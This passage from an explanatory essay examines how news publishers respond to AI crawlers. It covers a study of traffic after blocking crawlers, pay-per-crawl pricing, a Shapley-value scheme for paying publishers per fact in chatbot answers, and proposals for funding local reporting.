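The Comscore estimate matters most because it includes only visits by people, whereas some of the drop in the other two estimates might come from bots that no longer visit. But its interval includes zero, so blocking may not have reduced human traffic.

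The researchers found that traffic to the blocking sites wasn't already falling relative to the others, and that a recent drop in visits didn't predict which site would block next. They also assigned random blocking dates to the sites that later blocked, repeating this 50 times, and none of the false dates produced as large a drop as the real ones. Nineteen of the 24 blocking sites made no other changes to their robots.txt files around the same time.

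Zhao and Berman's explanation for the drop is less convincing. They suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting its website. But blocking a training crawler can't change a model already in use, and developers usually take months to train a new one. A drop within six weeks would have to come from blocking retrieval, a feature few people used in 2023, or from something else that happened at the same time. The study doesn't separate sites that blocked training crawlers from those that blocked retrieval.

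The effect also stops being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Among smaller sites, the researchers found no clear loss, and the estimate for those ranked 101st to 500th was slightly positive. Their main results cover only the period before May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results, so they may not apply to a publisher deciding today.

Even if the 7% drop in visits is real, the *Times* might be able to afford it. Its website had 6.73 billion visits in 2023, so the drop would be about 9 million visits a week. At an assumed two cents of revenue per visit, the *Times* would lose about $1.1 million over six weeks, much less than Amazon reportedly pays it each year. Blocking makes sense if it helps a publisher win a deal like that, but few small publishers can expect one.

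Blocking crawlers also has some legal value, because it counters OpenAI's claim that publishers gave implied permission for retrieval. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say they shouldn't need to block them, since copyright isn't an "opt out" system. A publisher that still wants to appear in chatbot answers can block only the training crawlers.

### Paying for each page or each fact

Publishers can also charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business both offer systems for this, as Mobius and colleagues describe. In a pay-per-crawl system, the publisher sets a price for each page, and a crawler must pay it to get the page. Small publishers can join without negotiating a contract with every AI company.

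The price per page is hard to set. At one cent per page, an average *Times* work would need 400,000 paid visits from crawlers to cover its cost of about $4,000. But a training crawler needs to collect a page only once, and a retrieval crawler may store a copy and use it to answer thousands of questions. If the publisher charges more, the crawler can get the same news from a competing publisher.

Mobius and colleagues propose paying publishers for the facts in a chatbot's answer instead of for pages. Their system uses a language model to split each news article into short statements of fact or comment. It groups statements from different publishers that mean the same thing and records who published each one and when. When a chatbot uses a statement in an answer, the system looks up which publishers to pay.

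Suppose 20 outlets report that a ceasefire has begun, and the payment for that fact is 20 cents. One rule splits the money equally, giving each outlet a cent. Another gives all 20 cents to the outlet that reported it first. A third gives more to outlets without which the answer would be incomplete.

All three rules are versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for paying each member of a group for what it adds, averaged over the orders in which the members could join. If a reader sees the 20 reports in random order, each outlet has a one-in-twenty chance of being the first to tell the reader about the ceasefire, so the outlets split the payment equally. If the reader sees them in order of publication, only the first outlet adds anything. In the ten-newspaper example, the random-order rule would give each paper $12 million, an equal share of the group's $120 million.

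The researchers tested their system on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war with Iran. When the system searched only the articles retrieved for each answer, 86.2% of the facts and comments appeared to come from one publisher, and the payment rules gave almost the same results. Searching the full collection of articles found many more copies. With those copies included, established publishers with large reporting staffs got 42% of the money under an equal split, and 46% to 50% if all the money went to whoever published first.

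Paying the first publisher therefore rewards original reporting, but only modestly in this test, and it moves money from many small outlets to a few large ones. It could also encourage outlets to publish stories before checking them, since the system doesn't verify statements. An equal split favors opinion over reporting, because fewer outlets repeat someone else's opinions than someone else's facts.

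The test covers a single war that hundreds of reporters followed, so duplication would probably be much lower for a school board meeting. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which runs its own marketplace and would be paying the publishers. The proposal explains only how to divide a sum of money among publishers, and the total would still depend on what they can withhold and what the law makes developers pay for.

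### Who pays for new reporting?

Developers need new reporting to keep their chatbots current, but AI may be weakening the businesses that pay for that reporting. Mobius and colleagues cite a finding that people clicked a search result on 8% of Google searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the searches that had one. A Microsoft executive, quoted by Davies and Guaglione, warned of a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web. *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Brent Hecht, a research director at Microsoft, wrote that large models are "a product that destroys its supply chain". Microsoft says that Hecht wasn't a decision maker and that it employed him to offer dissenting views.

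So far, the damage to publishers is uneven. Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers cut editorial hiring more than other hiring in the first period after ChatGPT's release. The *Times* had 13.35 million subscribers by the middle of 2026 and could pay for its reporting mostly from subscriptions. But PPC Land cites data showing that small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic over two years.

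Local papers were also in trouble long before chatbots. Sulzberger cites estimates that the United States has lost 75% of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers over two decades. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off 10 of the 18 reporters and three of the four editors at the *Idaho Statesman*. In Tacoma, Washington, the chain cut the reporter who covered city hall and the local schools.

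At an assumed $100,000 each, rehiring the ten Idaho reporters would cost $1 million a year. A developer with an annual compute budget of $40 billion spends that much in about 13 minutes. But each developer would prefer that somebody else paid, because its chatbot could repeat the reporters' findings as soon as the newspaper published them, whoever had funded the work.

Licence fees help only if they reach the people who do the work. The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, and French law entitles journalists to an appropriate share of such revenue. American law has no similar rule for staff reporters, whose employers usually own what they write. Wührl and colleagues note that some publishers license their writers' work without asking them, and warn that people will contribute less high-quality new material if they get nothing in return.

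Developers could hire their own reporters, but Sulzberger says technology companies have never seriously tried to do original reporting. Developers could also sign long contracts with local papers for early access to stories, which would give them a short lead over rivals. That lead might be worth paying for in financial news, where a few minutes matter, but probably not in coverage of a school budget vote.

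A levy on all developers would keep each from waiting for the others to pay. A 1% charge on a $40 billion compute budget would raise $400 million a year, enough for 4,000 reporters at $100,000 each. Somebody would have to decide which newsrooms got the money, and if the government did, reporters could come to depend on the officials they cover.
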